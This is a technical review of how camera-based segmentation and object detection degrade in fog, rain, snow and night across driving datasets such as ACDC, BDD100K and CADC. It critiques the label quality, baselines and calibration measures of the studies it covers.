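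Kurup and Bos report that the labelled part of WADS is over 7 GB and contains 3.6 billion points. That is about 2 bytes per point, less than a single coordinate normally takes up, so the number of points is probably too high.

They also claim that the weather in Seeing Through Fog isn't severe, meaning that it wouldn't make an experienced driver behave differently because of poor visibility or uncertain road conditions. That is hard to reconcile with the dataset's 1,000 frames of fog with less than 100 m of visibility, in which most drivers would slow down.

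WADS labels every snowflake, so it can show how accurate the CADC snowfall grades might be. Kurup and Bos ran DROR, the filter used to produce those grades, on 100 scans from heavy snowfall. It removed 91.9% of the snow points, but only 71.5% of the points it removed were snow. At these rates, a count of 750 removed points would correspond to about 580 real snowflakes, which would lower a drive's grade from "extreme" to "heavy".

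The error in CADC is probably smaller than this because Pitropov and colleagues counted only points within a few metres of the car, and this kind of filter tends to misclassify thin, distant objects such as treetops and power lines as snow. Still, a drive near the edge of one grade could easily belong in the next.

### BDD100K: many images, little fog

Tens of thousands of drivers recorded BDD100K with cameras in their own cars, mostly around New York and San Francisco, and uploaded the videos through the company Nexar. Yu and colleagues selected 100,000 clips of 40 seconds each from more than 50,000 rides. In each clip, annotators drew boxes around objects of ten classes in the frame at the tenth second, and gave the frame one tag each for weather, time of day and type of scene.

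The dataset thus shows the weather that people normally drive in, and the numbers reflect that. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, counted the images for each combination of tags in the 2018 version of the labels. Grouped by weather, their counts are:

| Weather tag | Training, day | Training, dawn or dusk | Training, night | Training, total | Validation, total |
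|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 12,454 | 2,004 | 22,884 | 37,344 | 5,346 |
| Partly cloudy | 4,262 | 570 | 49 | 4,881 | 738 |
| Overcast | 7,551 | 1,147 | 72 | 8,770 | 1,239 |
| Rainy | 2,522 | 328 | 2,208 | 5,070 | 738 |
| Snowy | 2,862 | 436 | 2,249 | 5,549 | 769 |
| Foggy | 48 | 15 | 67 | 130 | 13 |
| Undefined | 7,029 | 527 | 442 | 8,119 | 1,157 |
| All | 36,728 | 5,027 | 27,971 | 69,863 | 10,000 |

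The training totals include 137 images with no time-of-day tag. The labels of the official test images are not public, so researchers normally test on the validation images.

BDD100K has too few foggy images to be of much use for testing detectors in fog. The validation set has 13, only five of them taken in daytime, so detecting a few more or fewer cars would noticeably change the score. Michaelis and colleagues left fog out of their BDD100K tests for this reason. A researcher whose detector was trained only on clear images could also test it on the 130 foggy training images, but that would still give only 143 images, with no information on how thick the fog was.

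Rain (7% of the training images), snow (8%) and night (40%) are all common enough for a test. The share for night is somewhat below the half that Yu and colleagues report.

The images are also not fully independent. Each ride supplied up to two clips on average, and Becker and colleagues found that up to 48 images share the first part of their file name. They treated each of these groups as a single unit when calculating the uncertainty of their results.

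### How far the tags can be trusted

The tag "clear" in the table seems to mean different things by day and at night. By day, 34% of the training images are tagged clear and 32% are partly cloudy or overcast. At night, 82% are clear and fewer than 1% are cloudy. American nights are surely not that much clearer than the days, so annotators probably couldn't see clouds in a black sky. If so, "clear" at night means little more than that no rain, snow or fog was visible.

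As a result, 61% of clear training images are night images, compared with 44% of rainy and 41% of snowy images. Comparing clear with rainy images without accounting for the time of day can therefore hide part of the effect of rain, because darkness also lowers scores.

Michaelis and colleagues may have had this problem. They trained a detector on all the clear images and tested it on 725 images each of clear, rainy and snowy weather. If they picked the clear test images at random, about 440 of them were taken at night, compared with about 280 of the rainy ones. A fairer comparison would use only daytime images, which leaves 1,764 clear, 396 rainy and 422 snowy validation images.

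Michaelis and colleagues point out that images tagged as rainy often show only wet roads and no falling rain. Hnewa and Radha (2020), in *Object Detection Under Rainy Conditions for Autonomous Vehicles*, found that several show clear or cloudy weather. They therefore picked their rainy test images by hand, and matched the clear and rainy sets to within 3% in the number of vehicles, pedestrians, traffic signs and traffic lights. Picking by hand removes the dry images, but it may favour scenes where the rain is easy to see and so make the test harder than one in average rain.

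Neither paper gives the share of wrong tags. Yu and colleagues trained a network to predict the tags from the images, and its average accuracy was only 50 to 60% across the weather and scene tags. Wrong tags may be one cause, but the network could also have struggled with categories that are rare or hard to tell apart, such as partly cloudy and overcast. The weather is also undefined for 19% of the daytime training images.

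Wrong tags and mild weather both make a detector look more robust than it is. For example, if real rain lowers a detector's score by 8 points but a quarter of the "rainy" images are dry, the measured drop will be around 6 points. Without a severity tag, researchers can't correct for this by selecting only heavy rain. In their comparison of driving datasets, Bijelic and colleagues list BDD100K as having light but not heavy bad weather. Becker and colleagues also found that a detector behaved almost the same on daytime images of rain and snow as on clear ones. This fits that assessment, but wrong tags could also explain it.

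Tags for day and night are probably much more reliable, since the difference is usually obvious. Sakaridis and colleagues did find problems with the pixel labels of the night images when they inspected them for Dark Zurich. The boxes are a separate set of labels, so that finding doesn't directly apply to them. But the people who drew the boxes also had no daytime image to consult, and may have missed objects in the dark.

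The number of night images with pixel labels, 345, is oddly low. Yu and colleagues say they chose the 10,000 clips for pixel labelling at random, and 40% of the dataset is night, so about 4,000 of the labelled images should be too. Either the choice wasn't random or most of these night images lack a time-of-day tag. Either way, the pixel-labelled part of BDD100K is a poor guide to how common each condition is in the whole dataset.

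### What each dataset can test

No single dataset covers every condition, sensor and task. For fog, the options are ACDC for segmentation and Seeing Through Fog for detection with several sensors. For snow, CADC has the most detailed severity grades but no clear-weather images for comparison. BDD100K has many clear images, but its snow images aren't graded. The last column of the table lists what a tester can use as a baseline score. How much of a drop the tester can attribute to the weather depends largely on that baseline.

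| Dataset | Conditions | Sensors | Tasks | Normal-condition images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Fog, rain, snow and night, one at a time | One camera | Semantic segmentation; since the 2025 revision also object detection and panoptic segmentation | Same streets, partly labelled |
| Dark Zurich | Night | One camera | Semantic segmentation | Same streets, unlabelled |
| Seeing Through Fog | Light and dense fog, rain or snow, night; artificial fog of known density | Stereo, gated and thermal cameras, two lidars, radar | Object detection in 2D and 3D | Labelled, but not matched by street |
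| CADC | Four grades of snowfall, on bare and snow-covered roads | Eight cameras, one lidar | 3D object detection and tracking | None |
| BDD100K | Rain, snow and night, without severity; almost no fog | One camera | 2D object detection and tracking; segmentation, with unreliable labels at night | Labelled, but not matched by street |

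## How much does segmentation degrade in real fog, rain, snow and night?

ACDC shows the drop most clearly because it has 500 carefully labelled test images per condition and uses the same classes as Cityscapes. In 2021, networks trained on Cityscapes lost roughly half their score on ACDC. Newer models with large pretrained encoders, also trained for segmentation only on Cityscapes, lose about 4 or 5 points overall and about 10 at night. The scores below are mIoU on the ACDC test set unless noted otherwise.

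### Networks trained on clear days

For the ACDC paper, Sakaridis and colleagues ran a source-only evaluation of five networks trained on Cityscapes:

| Network | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | 46.4 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 41.6 |
| DeepLabv2 | 33.5 | 30.1 | 44.5 | 40.2 | 38.0 |
| HRNet | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 35.3 |
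| DANet | 34.7 | 19.1 | 41.5 | 33.3 | 33.1 |

Every network did best in rain and worst at night. Whether fog or snow was harder depended on the network.

HRNet scored 80.4 on Cityscapes and lost 45 points, or 56%, in bad conditions. The older DeepLabv2 scored 65.1 and lost 27 points, or 42%. HRNet was about 15 points better on clear days but almost 3 points worse in bad conditions, so the Cityscapes scores did not predict which network would perform better in bad conditions.

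The "All" column pools the pixels of all four conditions before calculating the IoU of each class, so it isn't the average of the other columns. Some papers report the average instead. For a RefineNet trained on ACDC, *LiDSeg* (2026) lists 65.3 pooled and 64.0 averaged, so comparing a pooled score with an averaged one can create a false difference of a point or more.

In the Dark Zurich paper, RefineNet and DeepLabv2, again trained on Cityscapes, scored 28.5 and 28.8 on that dataset, almost the same as their 29.0 and 30.1 on ACDC's night images. This suggests that the low night scores aren't specific to one test set. But the same team recorded both datasets in Switzerland with the same model of camera, so their agreement is weak evidence about nights elsewhere.

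### What labelled adverse images changed

When Sakaridis and colleagues trained HRNet on ACDC's 1,600 training images instead of Cityscapes, its score rose from 35.3 to 75.0. DeepLabv3+ rose from 41.6 to 70.0, RefineNet from 43.7 to 65.3 and DeepLabv2 from 38.0 to 55.3. HRNet went from the lowest score of the four to the highest.

The first labeled images helped most. DeepLabv2 scored 47.1 after training on 100 ACDC images, 49.3 with 200 and 55.3 with all 1,600. Training on those 100 images gave a higher score than training on the 2,975 Cityscapes images. Labeling them takes about 330 hours, at 3.3 hours per image.

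Unlabelled images were a poor substitute for labelled ones at the time. The team tried eight methods that adapt a Cityscapes model using unlabelled ACDC images, all with the DeepLabv2 architecture. Six made the model worse, and the best reached 45.7, below the model trained on 100 labelled images.

Sakaridis and colleagues suspected that networks like HRNet have enough capacity to overfit to Cityscapes. To test this, they trained HRNet on Cityscapes and ACDC together. It scored 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC, about as well on each as a network trained for that dataset alone. So one network can handle both, and adding adverse images did not hurt its performance in clear weather. This fits the overfitting explanation, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Cityscapes has no images of night or snow to learn from.

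Night remained the hardest condition even with labelled night images in training. The HRNet trained on ACDC scored 74.7 in fog, 77.7 in rain and 76.3 in snow, but only 65.3 at night.

About a quarter of that deficit comes from trucks, whose IoU was 18.8 at night and 72 to 74 in the other conditions. Since all classes count equally, trucks alone lowered the night score by almost 3 points. The IoU for trucks over all conditions combined was still 68.2, so they probably cover few pixels in the night images.

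### Training on one condition and testing on another

Sakaridis and colleagues tested how far training on one condition helps in another. They ran the four DeepLabv3+ copies from their confidence tests, each trained on the 400 training images of a single condition, on all four conditions. The first column of scores is for the network trained on Cityscapes, and each of the other columns is for one copy.

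| Tested on | Cityscapes network | Fog copy | Night copy | Rain copy | Snow copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 45.7 | 68.7 | 58.5 | 65.2 | 59.2 |
| Night | 25.0 | 40.7 | 59.2 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| Rain | 50.0 | 63.5 | 55.6 | 73.5 | 69.3 |
| Snow | 42.0 | 59.1 | 49.6 | 63.5 | 70.5 |

Every copy beat the Cityscapes network in every condition, including those it wasn't trained on. The copy trained on fog scored 40.7 at night, almost 16 points more than the Cityscapes network, although it was trained only on daylight images. Weather can't explain all of that gain, and some may come from the camera, which differs between Cityscapes and ACDC.

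In the same table, the night copy averaged 54.6 on the three daytime conditions, whereas the three daytime copies averaged 41.6 at night. Sakaridis and colleagues conclude that networks generalise better from night to the other conditions than from those conditions to night.

This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because night is harder for every copy, including the one trained on it. A fairer measure is how far each copy falls short of the copy trained on the condition being tested:

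| Condition paired with night | Shortfall of the night copy in that condition | Shortfall of that condition's copy at night |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 10.2 | 18.5 |
| Rain | 17.9 | 13.2 |
| Snow | 20.9 | 21.2 |
| Average | 16.3 | 17.6 |

By this measure, the asymmetry is clear for fog, reversed for rain and absent for snow. In fog, rain and snow, the copy trained on night images scored lower than the copies trained on the other two daytime conditions. The copy trained on rain transferred best, averaging 58.2 on the other three conditions.

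The stepwise adaptation method from the Dark Zurich paper raised RefineNet's night score from 29.0 to 40.8. It also raised the snow score by 7 points and the rain score by less than 2, but slightly lowered the fog score. In the matrix, by contrast, night training transferred best to fog. How well night training transfers therefore seems to depend on the method, and perhaps on the images.

Developers don't need separate networks for fog, rain, snow and night. Sakaridis and colleagues compared one HRNet trained on all four conditions with four specialists, using the matching specialist for each test image. The single network scored 75.0 and the specialists 70.9. The single network had four times as many training images as each specialist, which may fully explain its higher score.

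### Which classes fail

Two networks with the same mIoU can fail on different things, and some failures matter more to a driver than others. The table gives the IoU of six classes for DeepLabv3+, first after training on Cityscapes and then after training on the condition being tested:

| Class | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 82.3 → 93.8 | 73.0 → 94.7 | 74.4 → 92.8 | 73.9 → 91.9 |
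| Sidewalk | 57.6 → 77.4 | 20.8 → 75.9 | 29.8 → 77.4 | 32.6 → 70.9 |
| Vegetation | 76.0 → 87.7 | 42.9 → 76.1 | 88.7 → 94.2 | 77.8 → 92.0 |
| Terrain (such as grass) | 44.1 → 74.6 | 16.1 → 30.3 | 32.8 → 50.8 | 4.1 → 47.0 |
| Sky | 90.0 → 98.2 | 6.6 → 84.2 | 97.2 → 98.6 | 87.0 → 97.6 |
| Person | 9.6 → 53.5 | 19.2 → 67.4 | 36.7 → 70.8 | 25.1 → 78.2 |

Segmentation fails most completely on the sky at night. After training on Cityscapes, DeepLabv3+ had an IoU of 6.6 for night sky, and the other four networks scored between 0.1 and 2.9. The sky in Cityscapes is bright, so the networks had no examples of a black sky to learn from. Training on night images mostly fixed this.

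The failure to recognize sky lowers the night mIoU by almost 5 points on its own, and it also adds false positives to other classes, such as buildings and trees. A car can usually drive without knowing where the sky is, so this part of the drop probably exaggerates the danger. Even after training on night images, scores for vegetation, buildings and traffic signs were lower at night than in the other conditions. Sakaridis and colleagues attribute this to poor lighting.

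In snow, the main difficulty is the ground. Even after training on adverse images, the network had its lowest scores for both road and sidewalk in snow, which Sakaridis and colleagues attribute to snow cover making the two look alike. Confusing them matters more than missing the sky because a planner needs to know where the car may drive. Snow isn't the only cause of the confusion, since before that training the network did worse on sidewalks in rain and at night than in snow. The failure most specific to snow is terrain, on which the five Cityscapes networks scored between 0 and 4.1, presumably because the terrain in their training images was green or brown.

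In fog, segmentation does worst on people. DeepLabv3+ scored 9.6 on them after training on Cityscapes and 53.5 after training on fog. Both scores were lower than in any other condition. Sakaridis and colleagues suggest that distant people are especially hard to segment in fog because they have low contrast and cover few pixels. The people in the fog images may also have been farther away, which would lower the score even in clear air.

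People were harder to segment in fog than at night, although night had the lowest mIoU. The same was true for the HRNet trained on all four conditions, which scored 63.2 on people in fog and 72.1 at night. The night score may be too high because it excludes unlit pedestrians that the annotators couldn't make out.

Scores for rare classes can also vary widely. HRNet's IoU for riders in snow was 16.4 when it was trained only on snow and 69.6 when it was trained on all four conditions. That increase accounts for almost 3 of the 6 points its snow mIoU gained.

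### Large pretrained encoders

A segmentation network has an encoder, which turns the image into numerical features, and a decoder, which turns the features into a class for each pixel. Developers normally pretrain the encoder on other images, which for older networks usually meant ImageNet. Meta pretrained its DINOv2 encoder on 142 million unlabeled images. To use it for driving, researchers add a decoder and train the combination on Cityscapes.

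*First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman, 2024) gives the most direct evidence that pretraining matters. BRAVO tests the robustness of segmentation models, and one of its tracks allows training only on Cityscapes. The team won that track with a pretrained DINOv2 model and a single linear layer as the decoder.

They also compared two small encoders of the same size, with the same decoder. The one pretrained on ImageNet reached an average mIoU of 44.9 over five test sets, and the DINOv2 one reached 66.5. Only one of those test sets, ACDC, contains real bad weather. The other four are Cityscapes images with artificial changes, such as added raindrops or lens flare.

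The winning entry's score of 77.9 is on the challenge's own index and is not an mIoU on ACDC. The index combines segmentation accuracy, the quality of the model's confidence and the detection of unfamiliar objects.

Two other groups of researchers reported mIoU on the ACDC test set itself. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Stronger, Fewer, & Superior*, introduced Rein, which leaves the encoder unchanged and trains small modules between its layers. *SoMA* (2024) presents a method that adjusts only the least influential components of the encoder's weights. The table compares both with older models and with a DINOv2 model in which all the weights were trained:

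| Model | Segmentation training | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | Cityscapes | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 41.6 |
| HGFormer | Cityscapes | 69.9 | 52.7 | 72.0 | 68.6 | 67.2 |
| Rein with DINOv2 | Cityscapes | 76.4 | 70.6 | 78.2 | 79.5 | 77.6 |
| DINOv2, all weights trained | Cityscapes | 76.9 | 68.9 | 79.7 | 80.3 | 77.7 |
| SoMA with DINOv2 | Cityscapes | 76.8 | 73.2 | 80.2 | 79.8 | 78.8 |
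| HRNet | ACDC | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 |

Rein's rain score is the one that Wei and colleagues report. *SoMA* lists it as 79.4.

All three DINOv2 models beat the ACDC-trained HRNet in every condition, although their segmentation training included no adverse-condition images. A better encoder therefore helped more than training on 1,600 labelled images of those conditions. Those labels might also improve a DINOv2 model.

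Most of the improvement seems to come from the encoder, not the special training methods. Simply training all the weights gave 77.7, about the same as Rein and 1.1 points below SoMA. Differences this small may be chance. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, trained several versions of another model three times each, and the standard deviation across each version's three runs was typically 0.4 to 1.4 points on the ACDC validation images.

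The size of the training crops made a larger difference, especially at night. Networks usually train on square crops of the images. With crops of 512 × 512 pixels, SoMA scored 74.4 overall and 61.7 at night, and with 1024 × 1024 it scored 78.8 and 73.2. The night score rose by 11.5 points and the scores for the other conditions by only 2 to 2.5, so comparing two methods at night is of little use if their crop sizes differ. A larger crop shows more of the surroundings, which may help the network identify dark patches.

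*Rein++* (2025) compares more encoders, but it uses ACDC's 406 validation images and the smaller crops, so its scores aren't included in the table above. With a frozen encoder and a decoder trained on Cityscapes, the large version of DINOv2 scored 71.5, while CLIP, an encoder trained on images with captions, scored 56.0. InternVL scored 63.4 despite having 6 billion parameters to DINOv2's 300 million, so size alone doesn't make an encoder robust.

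Training all the weights on Cityscapes lowered DINOv2's score to 68.9, but this loss is not a general effect of training on clear images. The same procedure raised CLIP's score by 7 points and that of another encoder, EVA02, by 10. On the test set, with larger crops, DINOv2 trained this way also did no worse than Rein.

In a source-only evaluation, these models learn to segment only from clear images, but the encoder's 142 million pretraining images almost certainly include some streets at night and in snow. Li and colleagues point out that such collections contain far fewer images of bad weather than of good, but even a small share could be many more than the 4,006 images in ACDC. The results therefore show that a model can do well without labels for bad weather, but not that it can do well without ever training on images of it.

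### How large the remaining gap is

For Rein and SoMA, a rough normal-condition score comes from versions trained on synthetic street scenes plus a sixteenth of the Cityscapes training images. Both scored 82.5 on the Cityscapes validation images. A model trained on all of Cityscapes would probably do at least as well, so 82.5 is a cautious baseline. The absolute drops are then:

| Model | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
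|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet, from 80.4 | 42.0 | 59.8 | 35.6 | 45.3 | 45.1 |
| Rein, from 82.5 | 6.1 | 11.9 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| SoMA, from 82.5 | 5.7 | 9.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

Night is still the worst condition, followed by fog. SoMA's relative drop at night is 11%, compared with 74% for HRNet. In rain and snow, the remaining drops are so small that other differences between Cityscapes and ACDC could explain them or hide a larger effect.

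Part of the night gap may be impossible to close with a camera alone. Across the four conditions, about 7.5% of ACDC's pixels got their label only in the second pass. Discounting errors in invalid regions raised the 2021 networks' night scores by 8 or 9 points. If the newer models make mistakes in the same places, much of SoMA's 9-point drop could come from pixels that a person couldn't identify from the night image either.

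A newer encoder hasn't always brought a higher score. Li and colleagues used DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and also trained on ACDC's 1,600 training images without their labels, so their model isn't source-only. It reached 75.7, far above the 45.7 that the best method trained this way reached in 2021, but 3 points below SoMA, which used no ACDC images. The two models' encoders differ in type and size, so this comparison doesn't show that DINOv3 is worse or that the unlabelled images didn't help.

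Li and colleagues' model still has trouble with sky. Its IoU for that class is 77.4, whereas an earlier adaptation method, WA2Net, reached 95.6 despite a lower mIoU of 73.8. Li and colleagues suspect that their method is less effective on very dark nights, when sky and vegetation are hard to tell apart, and they saw the same weakness on Dark Zurich.

The small drops also apply only to large models. DINOv2's large version may be too demanding for an ordinary car's computer, so smaller networks matter too. *LiDSeg* describes an efficient network that scored 75.1 after training on ACDC's labels, the same as HRNet in 2021. Night was still its hardest condition.

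A high mIoU also doesn't mean that a model's confidence is reliable. Kerssies and colleagues tested the largest DINOv2 encoder with two decoders, their linear layer and the more complex Mask2Former, which Rein also uses. Mask2Former had a slightly higher mIoU, 78.2 compared with 77.6. But at a confidence threshold that kept 95% of the correctly labelled pixels, 64% of its wrongly labelled pixels also passed, compared with 38% for the linear layer, so a planner would get fewer warnings about Mask2Former's errors.

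## How much does camera-based object detection degrade?

Detectors trained on clear or daytime images degrade most at night, when their scores drop by about a quarter to more than half. For fog, rain and snow, one study measures a loss where another measures a gain, even on images from the same dataset. Much of this disagreement arises because the studies use different baseline scores and average over different classes.

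### Five detectors trained on clear days

Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors to find cars, buses, trucks and people, using 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K. They then tested the detectors, without adaptation, on 3,563 other clear daytime images from the same dataset and on ACDC's fog, rain, snow and night images.

Three of the detectors (YOLOv8n, YOLOv8m and YOLO11m) are YOLO models, which predict all boxes in a single pass over the image. The "n" model is small and the "m" models are medium-sized. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its box. DETR uses a transformer, a type of network that relates all parts of the image to one another, and outputs a set of boxes directly.

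The table gives the mAP50 of each detector and the change from its clear-weather score:

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 68.8 (+1%) | 51.7 (−24%) | 51.6 (−24%) | 31.7 (−54%) |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 66.9 (0%) | 50.5 (−25%) | 51.4 (−23%) | 31.6 (−53%) |
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | 60.8 (+1%) | 42.5 (−29%) | 46.1 (−24%) | 25.6 (−58%) |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 60.0 (+7%) | 45.2 (−19%) | 47.0 (−16%) | 27.8 (−50%) |
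| DETR | 27.9 | 27.1 (−3%) | 18.1 (−35%) | 21.1 (−24%) | 10.4 (−63%) |

Every detector lost at least half its score at night. In fog the largest drop was 3%, and three detectors scored higher than in clear weather, which the paper's formula records as a drop of zero. The clear images come from another dataset and may be harder, so fog probably didn't help those three detectors.

The ranking of these detectors hardly changed between conditions, unlike in segmentation, where the best network on clear days was one of the worst in bad conditions. YOLO11m scored highest in every condition, and only YOLOv8n and Faster R-CNN swapped places.

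Mahin and colleagues also rank the detectors by the average share of their clear score that they keep across the four conditions. Faster R-CNN ranks first at 80%, ahead of the two medium YOLO models at about 75%. But YOLO11m scored 4 to 9 points higher than Faster R-CNN in every condition, so it would still be the better choice of the two for bad weather.

DETR comes last with 69%, but this is weak evidence about transformers in general. Its clear-weather score was only half that of Faster R-CNN, so its training probably went badly, perhaps because all five detectors used the same learning rate. Each detector was trained only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

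### Too many rain images

The rain results have a problem, because Mahin and colleagues list 1,661 rain images but ACDC has only 1,000, and only 500 of those have public labels. Their counts for fog (490), snow (496) and night (487) make sense, since ACDC has public labels for 500, 500 and 506 images respectively. The few missing images probably contain none of the four classes.

A misprint is unlikely, because the study's object counts for rain are also too high. Sakaridis and colleagues count about 10,400 vehicles and 2,500 people in ACDC's public adverse-condition images. The study's fog, snow and night images contain 7,249 of those vehicles and 1,845 of those people, so its rain images should contain at most roughly 3,150 vehicles and 650 people. The study lists 7,950 vehicles and 1,826 people for rain.

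ACDC also has 1,003 normal-condition images with public labels. Even if all of them were in the rain set by mistake, the rain set would have only 1,503 images, so some images must appear more than once or come from another source.

How this affects the rain score depends on what the extra images are:

- Equal numbers of copies of every image would leave the score unchanged, because correct and false boxes would multiply alike. But 1,661 is not a multiple of three or four, so the copies can't be equal unless the team dropped many images.
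- Unequal copies would give some streets more weight than others.
- Clear images in the set would make the true drop in rain larger than the reported one.
- Rain images from another dataset would mean that the score isn't an ACDC result at all.

The reported drop of 19 to 35% in rain could therefore be too high or too low. The average over all conditions is much less sensitive to this error. Leaving rain out, YOLO11m keeps an average of 74.3% of its score in clear conditions, instead of 74.7%.

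### Which objects the detectors miss

The class scores of YOLO11m, the best of the five, show that weather affected the four classes very differently:

| Class | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 83.1 | 82.6 | 78.4 | 83.5 | 65.2 |
| Person | 63.9 | 57.3 | 48.8 | 57.5 | 41.8 |
| Truck | 63.4 | 65.9 | 49.9 | 39.2 | 5.7 |
| Bus | 62.3 | 69.3 | 29.9 | 26.0 | 13.9 |

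Detection scores for cars fell 6% in rain and 22% at night, but did not fall in snow. Scores for people fell about 10% in both fog and snow, 24% in rain and 35% at night. At night, scores fell 91% for trucks and 78% for buses. These two results are unreliable because the night images contain only 22 trucks and 57 buses, yet they make up half of the night average.

The paper also reports recall, the share of labelled objects that a detector finds, and precision, the share of its boxes that are correct. In clear weather, YOLO11m found 55% of the people, and 75% of its person boxes were correct. At night it found only 36%, but 74% of its person boxes were still correct. So the lower score for people comes from missed pedestrians, which are usually worse for a planner than false alarms. For cars, recall fell from 76% in clear weather to 60% at night, and precision fell from 85% to 69%.

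Some of those missed pedestrians may be people whom nobody could recognise from the night image alone. ACDC's boxes come from its segmentation labels, which are more complete than labels based only on the dark image. As in MUSES, more complete labels can by themselves lower a score, though nobody has measured this effect for detection.

### Whether the confidence scores can be trusted

A detector that makes more mistakes at night is less dangerous if its confidence falls too. Mahin and colleagues tested this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted each detector's boxes into bins by confidence. In each bin they compared the average confidence with the share of boxes that were correct, meaning that the class was right and the box overlapped the true one by more than 50%. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of boxes in each bin:

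ECE = Σ (boxes in the bin / all boxes) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a detector draws 100 boxes. It gives 40 of them a confidence of 90%, and 30 of those (75%) are correct, so the gap is 15 points. It gives the other 60 a confidence of 30%, and 15 of those (25%) are correct, so the gap is 5 points. The ECE is 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 5 = 9 points. A perfectly calibrated detector would have an ECE of 0.

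The results, in percentage points, were:

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| YOLOv8m | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| YOLO11m | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 20.2 | 24.4 | 28.4 | 23.7 | 25.6 |
| DETR | 43.8 | 53.1 | 54.8 | 53.9 | 57.9 |

Faster R-CNN and DETR were poorly calibrated in clear weather and worse in every adverse condition. Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show whether a detector is overconfident or underconfident, but Faster R-CNN was probably overconfident, since only 18% of the car boxes it predicted at night were correct.

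Mahin and colleagues conclude that the YOLO detectors' confidence scores are more reliable in bad conditions. The detectors' expected calibration error (ECE) is very low, but it may be a poor measure of safety because it covers only the boxes a detector draws, not the pedestrians it misses. At night, YOLO11m missed 64% of the people and still had an ECE of 1.4 points.

Boxes with very low confidence can also lower the ECE and make a detector look better calibrated than it is. A detector may output many boxes with confidence near zero, almost all of them wrong, so their confidence closely matches their accuracy. If there are enough of these boxes, they hide large gaps between confidence and accuracy among the few confident boxes that a planner would act on. The paper doesn't state a minimum confidence for the boxes it counts. This effect would explain why all three YOLO detectors seem better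 calibrated in bad conditions than in clear weather.

### Detectors tested on the same streets in good weather

The extended version of the ACDC paper allows a fairer comparison. Sakaridis and colleagues trained two detectors on Cityscapes and tested them on ACDC's adverse test images and on 500 normal-condition images from the same routes. The normal score therefore doesn't come from a second dataset. One detector is Faster R-CNN and the other is FCOS, which works in a single stage. They also trained both on labelled ACDC images, with a separate copy for each column of the table. The scores are mAP50 over eight classes:

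| Detector | Training images | Normal | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All adverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Cityscapes | 25.9 | 19.7 | 14.4 | 23.9 | 29.2 | 20.8 |
| FCOS | Cityscapes | 26.3 | 22.0 | 14.4 | 22.6 | 28.4 | 20.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | ACDC, same condition | 30.9 | 28.9 | 27.9 | 35.9 | 41.9 | 27.7 |
| FCOS | ACDC, same condition | 32.2 | 28.6 | 28.7 | 36.2 | 39.2 | 30.6 |

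Across all adverse images, the Cityscapes detectors' scores fell by about 5 points, or 20%. They fell by 44 to 45% at night, 16 to 24% in fog and 8 to 14% in rain. In snow, they were 8 to 13% higher than in normal conditions.

The detectors trained on 400 snow images also scored higher in snow than those trained on 800 normal-condition images scored in normal conditions. Snow almost certainly doesn't make cars easier to find, so the objects in the snow images are probably easier to detect for some other reason, such as being closer to the camera. This can happen even when the images come from the same route, because the traffic changes between drives.

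The class scores support this. Faster R-CNN, trained on Cityscapes, did better on cars in adverse conditions (51.9) than in normal ones (45.4), and about the same on pedestrians (22.8 and 22.1). Its overall drop comes mainly from two-wheelers:

| Class | Normal | All adverse |
|---|---|---|
| Rider | 32.2 | 12.2 |
| Motorcycle | 26.7 | 13.4 |
| Bicycle | 24.3 | 10.4 |

FCOS shows the same pattern. Few people cycle in snow or heavy rain, so these scores may depend on a small number of objects.

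Both detectors were weak, so their drops are limited evidence about better ones. Four more elaborate detectors trained on all of ACDC's adverse training images reached an mAP50 of 42 to 45, compared with 28 and 31 for Faster R-CNN and FCOS. Sakaridis and colleagues report these four detectors' scores by condition only for a related task, outlining each object instead of drawing a box around it. For DetectoRS, the best of the four overall, night was again the hardest condition and snow the easiest, with a strict AP of 16.5 at night, 24.9 in rain, 25.3 in fog and 29.8 in snow.

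Unlabelled images of adverse conditions helped less reliably than labelled ones. Sakaridis and colleagues tried four methods that adapt Faster R-CNN with unlabelled ACDC images. Two lowered its score slightly, and the best raised it from 20.8 to 25.9, close to the 27.7 it reached with labels.

### Earlier results within BDD100K

Michaelis and colleagues avoided a change of dataset altogether by training and testing on BDD100K. In 2019 they compared weather tags with a Faster R-CNN trained on clear images, and day with night using another trained on daytime images. The scores are the stricter AP, so they are lower than an mAP50 would be:

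| Training images | Test images | AP | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | 27.8 | |
| Clear | Rainy | 27.6 | 1% |
| Clear | Snowy | 23.6 | 15% |
| Day | Day | 30.0 | |
| Day | Night | 21.5 | 28% |

They also tried training on images repainted in artistic styles, but the scores here are for ordinary training. The tiny drop in scores in rain is weak evidence that rain is harmless, because BDD100K's rain is mild and many of its clear-weather images were taken at night.

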